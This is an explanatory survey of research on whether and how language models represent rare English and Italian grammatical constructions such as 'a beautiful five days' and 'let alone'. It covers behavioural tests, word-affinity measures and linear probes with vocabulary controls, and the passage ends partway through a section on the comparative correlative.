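# Features for rare grammatical constructions inside language models

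## What is a rare construction, and what is a feature of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context and learns its grammar from text. Many grammatical patterns, such as the agreement of a verb with its subject, appear in almost every sentence. A reader may meet others, such as "a beautiful five days" or "he won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", only once in tens of thousands of words. Researchers study whether some part of a model's internal state corresponds to such a rare pattern, whether that part also responds to phrases that only look similar, and whether the model's predictions depend on that part. The work combines construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, with interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

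### Five constructions

A construction is a learned pairing of a grammatical form with a meaning or use. In *Dancing with Deer*, a chapter written from a construction grammar perspective, Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) describe the form as a template with fixed words in some positions and open slots in others. Templates vary in size. "Unfair" is an instance of *un-* plus an adjective, and "below the belt" is both an ordinary prepositional phrase and an idiom meaning roughly "unfair". A table in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) ranges from the single word "banana", through "jog someone's memory", to the passive, where every content word is open. Construction grammar therefore treats vocabulary and grammar as one inventory.

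In the article + adjective + numeral + noun construction (AANN), such as "a beautiful five days in Texas", a singular article precedes a plural noun, and the adjective comes before the numeral. The ordinary order is "five beautiful days in Texas". The AANN needs an adjective, so "a five days" is ungrammatical. Not every adjective works, and Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, give "a blue five pencils" as a bad case. Colour applies to each pencil separately, while the AANN treats the whole group as one quantity.

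"Let alone" looks like a conjunction, but its grammar is more restricted than that of "and". *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences, following a classic analysis by Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor (1988). "Let alone" cannot join two full clauses, and it cannot appear in the first half of a sentence like "It is the red sunglasses that I couldn't afford". It usually needs a negation, so "I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate" is ungrammatical, although "You have enough material for a semester, let alone a week" is fine. It also places the two items on a scale, with the second ranked above the first. Someone who hears "I couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue box" concludes that the blue box is heavier, although no word in the sentence means "heavier".

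The comparative correlative is the pattern in "the more you read, the less you know". It joins two phrases that each begin with "the" and a comparative, to say that one quantity varies with the other. Bonial and colleagues point out that neither half belongs to any clear syntactic category, but the halves have to match. English speakers accept "The more, the merrier" but not *"The more carefully you do your work, the easier".

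In the noun-preposition-noun construction, the same noun appears on both sides of a preposition, normally without an article, as in "day to day" or "word for word". In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) study only the preposition "to" and find two broad meanings even there, succession ("moment to moment") and juxtaposition ("chest to chest"). No slot holds a fixed word, so a learner has to generalize over whole classes of nouns and prepositions, as *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) emphasizes. The construction also has natural distractors, which are strings that look like instances but are not. For example, "sticking plastic to plastic" contains the right sequence only because the verb happens to take the same noun twice.

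Topicalization puts a phrase at the front of the sentence, as in "The bagel, I liked." Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, group it with constructions such as questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate"). All of them contain a filler-gap dependency, a link between a displaced phrase ("the bagel") and the empty position where a reader understands it (after "liked").

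### How rare they are

Researchers have counted several of these constructions. BabyLM is a collection of about 100 million words, assembled to train models on roughly the amount of language a child meets. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, searched the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), a large general corpus, for "let alone" and related constructions. Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues (2024), in *UCxn*, counted noun-preposition-noun phrases in the English Web Treebank, a much smaller corpus of 16,622 grammatically annotated sentences.

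| Construction | Corpus | Count | Roughly, per million words | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANN | BabyLM | 2,448 | 24 | Misra and Mahowald |
| Let-alone | BabyLM | fewer than 300 | under 3 | Scivetti and colleagues (2025) |
| Let-alone | COCA | 8,311–8,631 per billion | 8.5 | Scivetti and colleagues (2026) |
| Noun-preposition-noun | English Web Treebank | 21 | 83 | Weissweiler and colleagues |
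| Topicalization | English Web Treebank | 6 | 24 | Boguraev and colleagues |

A rate based on six sentences is unreliable by itself, so the comparison within the treebank is more informative. The same search found 504 restrictive relative clauses, 84 times as many. Rates also depend on genre, and "let alone" is about three times as frequent in COCA as in BabyLM.

Counting a string can overstate how often a construction occurs. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) searched the training text of one small model and found "much less" 765 times and "let alone", which has a similar meaning, 439 times. They estimated, using a larger model to sort the cases, that nearly all the instances of "let alone" were the construction, but only about 100 of those of "much less" were. Most instances of "much less" were comparisons like "John worked much less than Mary". The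 higher string count is therefore a poor reason to expect "much less" to be easier to learn.

A rare construction is one that seldom occurs in running text, regardless of how common its words are. "Let alone" is a rare construction, although "let" and "alone" are both common words. This is different from a rare word in a common construction. "The armadillo was hit by a car" has an unusual noun in an everyday passive, and a model may mishandle the noun but handle the passive correctly. Rare constructions also differ from exceptions, which are words or phrases to which an otherwise productive rule applies only partly or not at all. For example, "The meeting lasted an hour" has no passive (*"An hour was lasted by the meeting"), although "last" is a common verb and the passive is a common construction. A learner has to infer that the combination is missing from the language, and its absence from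 a text is weak evidence of that.

### Why linguists care about them

Interest in rare constructions comes partly from a dispute over "core" and "periphery". Bonial and colleagues, who take one side in it, say that the generative tradition going back to Chomsky's work of the 1950s kept its general rules for the core of a language and relegated idioms to the periphery, as frozen chunks that speakers memorize. But speakers can rearrange many idioms. "The beans that Nathan spilled" keeps its idiomatic meaning, although "the bucket that Grandpa kicked" loses it. Speakers must therefore store some syntax with individual idioms, which blurs the line between rules and vocabulary. Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor concluded that any grammatical machinery strong enough to handle "let alone" would also handle ordinary sentences. A generative linguist can reply that a theory of general principles has to set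 something aside, and that flexible idioms don't show the principles to be wrong.

The other reason to study rare constructions is to understand how people learn from little evidence. English speakers accept "surprising though I know it may be that…", and Misra and Mahowald observe that many of them have plausibly never encountered such a sentence. Chomsky and others have taken such judgements as a sign of innate linguistic knowledge. The rival explanation is that people generalize from more common patterns with a related structure.

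Language models can be used to test whether a general statistical learner could do that, provided it has not simply memorized the answer. Memorization comes in degrees. A learner might have learned only the string "a beautiful five days in Texas", or also that other places can replace Texas, or that "an astonishing 200 pages" follows the same pattern. Beyond that, it might have learned why "a blue five pencils" is unacceptable. The amount of training text matters because it affects how much a learner could memorize. Rozner and colleagues cite estimates that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while RoBERTa, a widely studied model from 2019, was trained on about 30 billion.

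### Inside the network

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 in the models that Misra and Mahowald trained). Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Leaving out some normalization steps, the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

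$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and most of the methods for finding features start from activations of this kind. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

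Causal models, such as the GPT series, predict the next token from the text before it, while masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. This difference affects the token positions at which one can look for a construction. After "a beautiful five", a causal model cannot yet distinguish "a beautiful five days" from "a beautiful five-bedroom house", whereas a masked model can use the whole phrase at every position.

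### Surprisal and minimal pairs

Before opening up a network it is sensible to check its behaviour, and the usual measure is surprisal, the negative log probability of a word in its context:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Surprisals add up along a string, so a lower total means a more probable string.

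A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the grammatical property under test. Suppose that a causal model has read "She spent a" and that it assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| Continuation | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful five days | 1/128 (7 bits) | 1/512 (9 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 18 bits |
| *five beautiful days | 1/256 (8 bits) | 1/4096 (12 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 22 bits |

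The good order wins by 4 bits, which makes it $2^4 = 16$ times as probable, and most of the difference arises at the second word. Both strings contain the same three words, so word frequency cannot explain the result. Other comparisons lack that protection. Misra and Mahowald also test versions without the article, the adjective or the numeral, and for these they use a corrected score, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

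$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)}$$

Here $p_m$ is the model's probability for the phrase $C$, $p_u$ is the phrase's probability based on word frequencies alone, and $|C|$ is the phrase's length. The model scores a point only if the well-formed phrase beats all four bad versions, which guessing would achieve 6.25% of the time.

Some tests need a second pair as a control. "Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box" is ungrammatical, but a model might give "couldn't" a higher probability than "could" here for reasons unrelated to "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues (2025) therefore run the same contrast with "and", where both versions are grammatical. If changing "couldn't" to "could" adds 7 bits in the "let alone" sentence and removes 2 bits in the "and" sentence (invented numbers again), the item counts as correct because the change adds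 more bits with "let alone".

The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. A typical item contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with the ungrammatical "Many girls insulted herself". *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers and finds that 29 of the 42 studies that used any benchmark used BLiMP. The models in those studies average 72%, against 50% for guessing. BLiMP is limited to constructions that have close minimal pairs, and some do not. For noun-preposition-noun phrases, Scivetti and Schneider used distractors from real text instead. The reviewed evidence is also lopsided, since 69% of the articles test only English and 30% of the individual results concern BERT.

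### What "feature" can mean

Good scores on minimal pairs don't show how the network achieves them, so researchers study features. Here, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents in its activations. People also use the word for whatever in the network represents that property, which could be one of several things.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single coordinate of one of the network's internal vectors. A more general candidate is a direction. If $a$ is a vector of length 1, the dot product $a \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ points along $a$, and a high value might indicate an AANN. Boguraev and colleagues look for filler-gap dependencies as a single learned direction in a layer's output. A property with several independent aspects may need more than one number, and then the candidate is a subspace spanned by several directions. The last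 candidate is a latent, one of the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active latents out of a large dictionary. Each latent has its own direction, but training produces these directions without linguistic labels, and a latent may not correspond to a feature of the model.

Single neurons would be the most convenient, and they are unreliable. The usual explanation is superposition: a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Take a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, and put three features in it at 120 degrees to one another:

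$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the second feature is present, the activation is $f_2$. Its dot product with $f_2$ is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values recovers the right answer. The first coordinate, treated as a neuron, changes whenever any of the three features is present, so it doesn't track any single one. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both present, their dot products drop to 0.5 each because the features share the same space. This interference is a small problem when features seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Small artificial networks show superposition clearly, but it is less certain how closely large language models follow the same scheme.

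### Three claims to keep apart

A reported feature for noun-preposition-noun phrases could mean any of three things. It could mean that the information is present, so that a small classifier (a probe) can identify the construction from the model's activations on "moment to moment". It could mean that a unit responds selectively, so that some neuron, direction or latent is active on "moment to moment" and "chest to chest" but not on "plastic to plastic". Or it could mean that the model uses the information, in which case changing that part of the activation should change the model's predictions in the expected way.

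None of these guarantees the next. An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text, so a probe may detect something that no later layer uses. A selective unit can be a by-product with no influence on the output. The output can also depend on information that no single unit is selective for, if the network spreads that information over many units that each respond to other things as well.

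Graichen and colleagues checked 147 studies that used probes, and 85% of them reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate barely differed between grammatical phenomena, although the models' behaviour differed a good deal. If probes succeed about equally on what a model does well and what it does badly, their success is weak evidence of what the model uses. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as replacing part of the activation on one sentence with the corresponding part from another, and only 19% of the work in the review includes one.

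## Do language models handle rare constructions well enough for there to be something to find?

Language models, including some trained on no more text than a child hears, handle many rare constructions well enough to justify searching for representations of them. There is little point in searching a network for a representation of "a beautiful five days" if its predictions treat the phrase as an error. Models do worse on idioms and the grammar of individual rare verbs.

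### GPT-3 and "a beautiful five days"

Mahowald (2023) ran an early test of the AANN in *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*. He gave GPT-3 eight example sentences marked "good" or "bad", then the sentence under test, and used the probability of the model's answer as a rating. He included "Malevolent floral candy is delicious" among the "good" examples so that the model would not reject every improbable string. He checked the prompt on CoLA, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with acceptability judgements. GPT-3 matched the published judgement 84% of the time, while human annotators agree with one another 86% of the time.

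He then compared the AANN with the default order and with four degraded variants:

| Version | Example | GPT-3's rating relative to the AANN |
|---|---|---|
| Default order | five beautiful days | 0.00 |
| No article | beautiful five days | −0.20 |
| Article before the default order | a five beautiful days | −0.22 |
| Singular noun | a beautiful five day | −0.72 |
| No adjective | a five days | −0.87 |

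Mahowald also collected ratings from 126 people. Like GPT-3, they rated the AANN about as highly as the default order and rated all four degraded variants lower. But they gave the four similar scores, between 0.46 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas GPT-3 gave nearly 0.8 to the versions with a missing article or the wrong order.

A larger experiment crossed types of adjective with types of noun. Both people and GPT-3 gave the lowest ratings to phrases with colour and size adjectives, such as "a blue five pencils". As linguists had claimed, people preferred adjectives like "beautiful" with nouns of time ("days") rather than nouns for objects or people, but GPT-3 showed no significant difference. Linguists had also claimed that "a beautiful mere five days" is better than "a mere beautiful five days". GPT-3 slightly favoured the opposite order and people had no clear preference, so the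 linguists' claim may be wrong.

How rare an AANN is also depends on its adjective. Mahowald found 24 AANNs per million tokens in a web corpus, compared with 457 phrases in the default order. Most of the AANNs had adjectives of quantity, such as "a mere five days". None of the 200 he read had an adjective like "beautiful", which describes the days themselves, so AANNs of that kind must be much rarer than the overall count suggests.

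This result comes from a model several generations out of date. That version of GPT-3 had also received training beyond word prediction, so its ratings don't show what word prediction alone can teach. Misra and Mahowald later found a preference for well-formed AANNs in small models trained only to predict words, even when the construction was removed from the training text. Results for other constructions were more mixed, especially in tests of meaning.

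### Measuring how words constrain each other

Prompting can underestimate a model, because a wrong answer may come from mishandling the question. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* works instead with the probabilities that RoBERTa assigns to hidden words. Its basic measure, global affinity, is the probability of a word given everything on both sides of it. If $s \setminus \{i\}$ is the sentence $s$ with word $i$ hidden, the global affinity of that word is

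$$P^{\,i}_{s \setminus \{i\}}(w_i)$$

A high value means that the context leaves little choice, but it doesn't show which part of the context is responsible. Local affinity does this for pairs of words. One hides another word $j$ as well and measures how much the prediction at position $i$ changes:

$$a_{i,j} = \text{JSD}\left(P^{\,i}_{s \setminus \{i\}},\; P^{\,i}_{s \setminus \{i,j\}}\right)$$

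JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

Take "It rained day after day", and suppose that only three words could fill the last position. With invented probabilities:

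| Hidden words | day | lunch | dark | Local affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last "day" only | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| last "day" and first "day" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| last "day" and "rained" | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The last "day" has a global affinity of 0.8. Hiding the first "day" as well makes "It rained shortly after lunch" plausible, and the prediction changes a lot. The average of the two distributions is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and each of the two sums in the formula is $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28$. Hiding "rained" makes almost no difference. The last noun therefore depends on the first noun and hardly at all on the verb, as expected for a noun-preposition-noun phrase.

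### Constructions that look the same

The most demanding test of these measures uses three sentence types with the same surface pattern:

- "It was so big that it fell over" (the size caused the fall)
- "I was so happy that I was freed" (the release caused the happiness)
- "I was so certain that I saw you" (neither caused the other)

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do not reliably distinguish the first type from the other two. Their classifiers used the internal vectors of GPT and Llama models and were right between 68% and 87% of the time.

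Only the first type needs the word "so". One can say "I was very happy that I was freed", but not *"It was very big that it fell over". If RoBERTa's predictions reflect this difference, "so" should have a high global affinity only in the first type. A single cut-off at 0.78 on that affinity sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly, with no trained classifier. That score came after the researchers reviewed 11 apparent errors, relabelling three of the sentences and dropping three others. Reviewing only the errors could only raise the score, but without the review it would still have been about 96%. The five remaining errors include "a friend was so adamant that I tried it", where a reader could briefly take the friend to be insisting on a fact.

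Local affinity also links "so" to the correct "that" when a sentence has several. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my mom", "so" belongs with the second "that", which introduces the consequence. The researchers assembled 31 such sentences, partly by inserting extra clauses. In all 31, "so" had its highest affinity with the correct "that", even in a sentence with five. This rules out a simple preference for the nearest "that". The evidence for separating the happy type from the certain type is less convincing, because the researchers had only 40 usable sentences and used those same sentences to pick the five affinities that differed most.

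RoBERTa also did well on more abstract patterns. In comparative correlatives ("the more you read, the less you know"), 99 comparative words were hidden, and in 98 cases at least 99% of the likely replacements were also comparatives. The noun-preposition-noun phrases tested used randomly chosen nouns, most of which RoBERTa had probably never seen in the construction. Affinities were high with "upon" and "after" and lower with "by" and "to", which matches linguists' descriptions of which prepositions are most flexible. RoBERTa also had some odd failures. After "automation after", it rated dates such as "1945" as more likely than a second "automation", which it gave a probability of 1.7%.

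### Models trained on a child's share of text

RoBERTa learned from far more text than a child hears, so Rozner and colleagues repeated the tests on eight models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge, which limits training text to 100 million or 10 million words. The table shows some of the results, all as percentages. The columns for "so … that" and idioms show how often a true instance gets a higher affinity than a lookalike, where chance is 50%. The comparative column shows how many of the likely replacements are comparatives, and the other columns show average global affinities.

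| Model | Training words | "so … that" | "let" (alone) | "much" (less) | Noun upon noun | Comparative slot | Idiom or literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 30 billion | 99.4 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 99.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 93.5 | 94.7 | 62.3 | 81.3 | 99.7 | 55.3 |
| LTG-BERT | 100 million | 84.2 | 43.9 | 22.4 | 65.7 | 96.5 | 39.9 |
| ELI5 | 100 million | 46.5 | 9.4 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 81.8 | 37.1 |
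| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 85.2 | 45.3 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 96.4 | 41.7 |

GPT-BERT, the winner of the challenge, comes close to RoBERTa on most constructions despite training on 300 times less text. Its score of 81.3 on phrases like "noun upon noun" covers only acceptable phrases that never occur in its training text, so it can't have memorized them. The other models with the same word limit did much worse, so architecture and training matter as well as the amount of text. Across the eight models, construction scores rose with general BabyLM scores (average correlation 0.78).

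The models did much worse on "much less" than on "let alone", which fits how few true instances of "much less" the training text contains. They failed most clearly on idioms. Several small models scored below 50, meaning they gave *lower* probabilities to words in figurative uses than in literal ones. Rozner and colleagues suggest that a model can learn an idiom only if it appears in the training text, while it can extend an abstract pattern to new words. The BabyLM limit also matches only the amount of language children hear, not the kind.

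### Agreement and the border with meaning

BLiMP leaves out most of the constructions above, but it shows which kinds of grammar are hard for models. Graichen and colleagues compared scores by category and found that the median model scored above 85% in every agreement category. Medians were below 75% for several phenomena at the border of syntax and meaning, including binding (which noun "herself" can refer to), words like "ever" that need a negation or something similar, and argument structure (which verbs take an object). Ellipsis was an exception, possibly because BLiMP tests only an easy kind. The best model equalled or beat human performance in 7 of 11 categories, so these are differences in difficulty rather than fixed limits.

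The review also pools 1,557 scores from outside the benchmarks, covering 113 languages. In these, models score below average on negation and on a category that combines argument structure and constructions. This evidence is rougher, because the materials vary widely and one study supplies 77% of the agreement scores. Still, rare constructions often depend on information that models have trouble with, such as the negation that usually goes with "let alone". The reviewers estimate that accuracy drops by about 7 points with each step down a five-level scale of a language's digital resources, so results for English probably overstate how well models handle other languages.

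### Rare words in common constructions

A model could also fail on a rare construction because the words in it are rare. White and Arase (2026) tested the effect of rare words separately in *FreqBLiMP* by rebuilding all 67 BLiMP sentence patterns with words from three frequency bands. Words in the most common band occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, and those in the rarest band occur fewer than 0.2 times per million.

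White and Arase scored each pair of sentences by comparing their probabilities, and separately by asking the model whether each sentence was acceptable. Across seven open models without instruction tuning, overall accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower in the rarest band. But averages over six of the models show that this small drop combines large changes in both directions.

| Contrast | Common words, by probability | Change with rare words | Common words, by question | Change with rare words |
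|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: "avoided by Irene" / *"responded by Irene" | 79.9% | −14.1 | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Missing object: "Shysters thieve" / *"Shysters chasten" | 66.6% | −1.6 | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Reflexive gender: "every opa … himself" / *"itself" | 97.4% | −7.5 | 97.9% | −8.5 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 65.5% | +9.1 | 82.3% | +5.0 |

The losses occur where the answer depends on a fact about a particular word. To rank "Splicers weren't readjusted" above *"Splicers weren't flounced", a model needs the information that "flounce" normally takes no object, and it has few chances to learn this about a rare verb. Agreement, by contrast, is visible in the word endings, whatever the words are. Rare words can even help by removing misleading neighbours. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have"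 makes the wrong verb form more likely, an effect that rarer nouns don't have.

Some of the decline comes from the test sentences. Three native speakers judged a sample of pairs. For the patterns where models had declined, they could not decide on 32.5% of the pairs with the rarest words, compared with 15.6% of those with common words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three judged as intended, the models' decline on the question-based score shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. The scoring method also matters, since the drop in the missing-object row appears in the question-based score but barely appears in the probability score.

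### One representation or many cues

In Mahowald's test, a model could reject "a beautiful five day" simply because "five" normally takes a plural noun, and "a five days" because "a" seldom comes directly before a numeral. A few such local cues might be enough to sort all the variants correctly, without any representation of the AANN as a whole. GPT-3's uneven ratings are consistent with this explanation, but also with a single representation that affects some predictions more than others.

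*FreqBLiMP* makes familiar word combinations less plausible as a general explanation for models' accuracy. In the rarest band, 86% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original BLiMP, yet average accuracy is only 3.7 points lower. Models could still be relying on more abstract cues, such as "numeral, then plural noun".

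Affinities can't settle the question either, as *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* acknowledges. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" has a global affinity of 0.92, mostly because of "hammer", which is related to it by topic. The measures can also miss a real dependence. In "My favorite band is Green Day", the name has a clear local affinity with "band". In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", that affinity almost disappears, because either "band" or "concert" is enough to predict the name, so hiding one has little effect. Two models could even assign the same probability to every sentence in these tests while one uses a single direction for the AANN and the other uses several unrelated cues, and the difference would appear only in their activations.

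## Can a construction be read off a model's activations with a probe?

Probes have worked for the few constructions that researchers have tried. Given only a model's activations, a simple classifier can usually distinguish a noun-preposition-noun phrase or a comparative correlative from a lookalike. It is harder to work out whether the classifier detects the construction, the words that tend to appear in it, or some broader property, such as whether the sentence is grammatical.

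### How a linear probe works

Researchers train a probe on a model's activations without changing the model. Scivetti and Schneider used probes to test whether BERT distinguishes "I was living moment to moment" from distractors such as "sticking plastic to plastic". They searched COCA for phrases made of a noun, "to" and the same noun again, and ended up with 6,599 true instances and 456 distractors.

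They trained a separate probe for each of BERT's 12 layers, using the vector for "to", which some linguists regard as the head of the phrase. Because BERT is a masked model, this vector can contain information about the nouns on both sides.

Each vector $h$ has 768 numbers. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

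$$P(\text{construction} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If $y_i$ is 1 for a construction and 0 for a distractor, and $p_i$ is the probe's probability for sentence $i$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

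An invented example uses two numbers per vector, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. If "to" in "moment to moment" has the vector (1.5, 0.5), the sum is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$ and the probability is 0.88. If "to" in "plastic to plastic" has the vector (0.2, 0.9), the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the probe correctly labels the first phrase as the construction and the second as not.

The boundary between a linear probe's two answers, where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, is flat, so a successful probe shows that one direction in activation space separates the two groups. Researchers prefer a simple classifier because a more powerful one could compute the answer by combining other information in the activations.

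Even a linear probe can overfit its training sentences. Scivetti and Schneider trained on fewer than 600 sentences, and a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can separate almost any 600 points, however they are labeled, so only the accuracy on new sentences is informative. Those sentences must also contain new nouns, because a probe that has learned to recognize "day" will get every "day to day" right. They kept at most 20 sentences per noun and put all of a noun's sentences in the same set, either training or test. The test set had 1,409 constructions but only 72 distractors, so the results for distractors are less certain.

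### What the nouns give away

The probe's accuracy passed 90% by layer 5 and remained high with only 10 training examples of each kind. But vocabulary can still provide clues when the nouns are new, because the construction favours nouns for times and body parts. A probe could generalize from "day" to "week" without any information about the phrase as a whole.

As a lexical baseline, Scivetti and Schneider trained the same kind of classifier on only the noun's GloVe vector, which is the same in every context. It was right about 68% of the time. BERT's advantage of more than 20 points must come from something else in the sentence, though not necessarily from the construction. For instance, the baseline has no information about verbs like "stick", which are typical of the distractors.

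Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, show the risk of not controlling for vocabulary. They compared four constructions, with 200 sentences for each, and found that the "way" construction ("He fought his way to the top") formed the most compact and isolated cluster. They attribute this to its unusual syntax and meaning, but every sentence in that group contains the word "way", which might alone explain the result.

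Another worry is that the probe learns the task by itself, so that its accuracy reflects its own flexibility instead of the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task. One gives each word a random label, trains an identical probe on those labels and compares the two:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

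A probe that can memorize arbitrary labels does well on both the real task and the control task, so it has low selectivity. Scivetti and Schneider gave each noun a random label, and the control probe scored about 50%, which is chance. This was almost bound to happen in their design, because the test nouns never occur in training and nothing predicts a new noun's random label. Even a very flexible probe would score near chance. Keeping the training and test nouns separate is therefore the stronger safeguard against memorization here.

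Scivetti and Schneider also tested whether the probe depended on word order. They rearranged "Go room to room removing anything you don't need" into "Go to room room…", "Go room room to…", "Go to room…" and "Go room to…", and ran the probe on these versions without retraining it. In layers 1 to 3 it often accepted them, which suggests that it was relying on the words rather than their order. In later layers it mostly rejected them, and it did best at layer 9. It reliably rejected the versions with "to" at the end of the phrase ("Go room room to…" and "Go room to…") from about layer 4, and the others from about layer 7 or 8. One possible reason is that BERT's early layers link a preposition more closely to the next word than to the previous one. Another is that "Go to room" sounds more like English than "Go room room to".

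In a last experiment, the probe also had to identify the phrase's meaning by choosing between succession ("moment to moment"), juxtaposition ("chest to chest") and distractor. It correctly identified nearly 80% of the cases in each class, compared with an average of 54% for GloVe and 33% for guessing. But it labelled too many true constructions as distractors, an error that matters more for rarer constructions.

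### Harder distractors in Italian

The English distractors are all very similar. In most of them, "to" belongs with the verb, so a probe could succeed by detecting that pattern without detecting anything specific to the construction. Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) made this criticism in *'Layer su Layer'* and tested a wider range of distractors in Italian. They studied phrases with "a" ("at" or "to") and "su" ("on"), using 1,281 constructions and 989 distractors of eight types.

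Some of these distractors are accidental repetitions, such as "donne su donne" in a sentence about women writing about women for women. Others are different constructions that also repeat a noun, such as "da agenzia ad agenzia" ("from agency to agency") and "aggiunse irritazione a irritazione" ("added irritation to irritation"). To reject the second kind, a probe needs to distinguish one meaningful pattern from another. The same noun could appear in training with one label and in the test with the opposite label, which penalizes a probe that relies on the noun.

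Gorzoni and colleagues varied the distractors in training but always tested on the full range:

| Distractors in training | Training sentences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 480 | High accuracy; most of the few errors are distractors accepted as constructions |
| Only accidental lookalikes | 280 | Slightly lower; more errors on other constructions |
| Only other constructions | 220 | Slightly lower; more errors on phrases with "su" |

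In the second row, the probe had apparently learned to separate conventional patterns from accidental ones, which isn't the distinction the researchers wanted. In the third row, 105 of the 110 training distractors contained "a", so the preposition itself had become a clue. That bias disappeared when the researchers replaced the preposition with the model's placeholder for unknown words and used the placeholder's vector. Overall accuracy was about the same with the placeholder, so the probe doesn't need the identity of the preposition.

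These results held for four models, two trained on Italian and two multilingual. The advantage over the lexical baseline was weaker than in English, since the activations beat it only from the middle layers on. This baseline used FastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words. On the English data, FastText and GloVe gave quite different baselines, so the apparent contribution of context depends partly on the choice of word vectors.

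Gorzoni and colleagues distinguished the meanings of succession, juxtaposition and accumulation. In accumulation, a plural noun with "su" suggests a great quantity. Only activations from BERT's highest layers beat a baseline that included the noun's ending. Many of the errors involved phrases like "porta a porta" ("door to door"), which the annotators had labelled as succession and the probe as juxtaposition. The boundary between these two meanings may not be sharp, since a door-to-door salesman visits one door after another, but the doors are also next to each other.

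The best evidence for an abstract representation comes from testing the probe on new prepositions. After training on "a" and "su", it classified 100 phrases with "per" ("by") and "dopo" ("after"). Accuracy with the placeholder approached 90% in the final layers, while both lexical baselines dropped. However, all 100 phrases express succession, so a probe generally biased towards that answer would also have scored well.

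### The comparative correlative

Another way to control for vocabulary is to build both kinds of sentence from the same words. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues did this for the comparative correlative in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (2022). Half of a true instance might be "The harder the two cats fight", and the matching distractor would be "The harder two fight the cats". They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a logistic regression on the average. An average of plain word vectors is the same in any order, so the probe can't separate the two by vocabulary alone.

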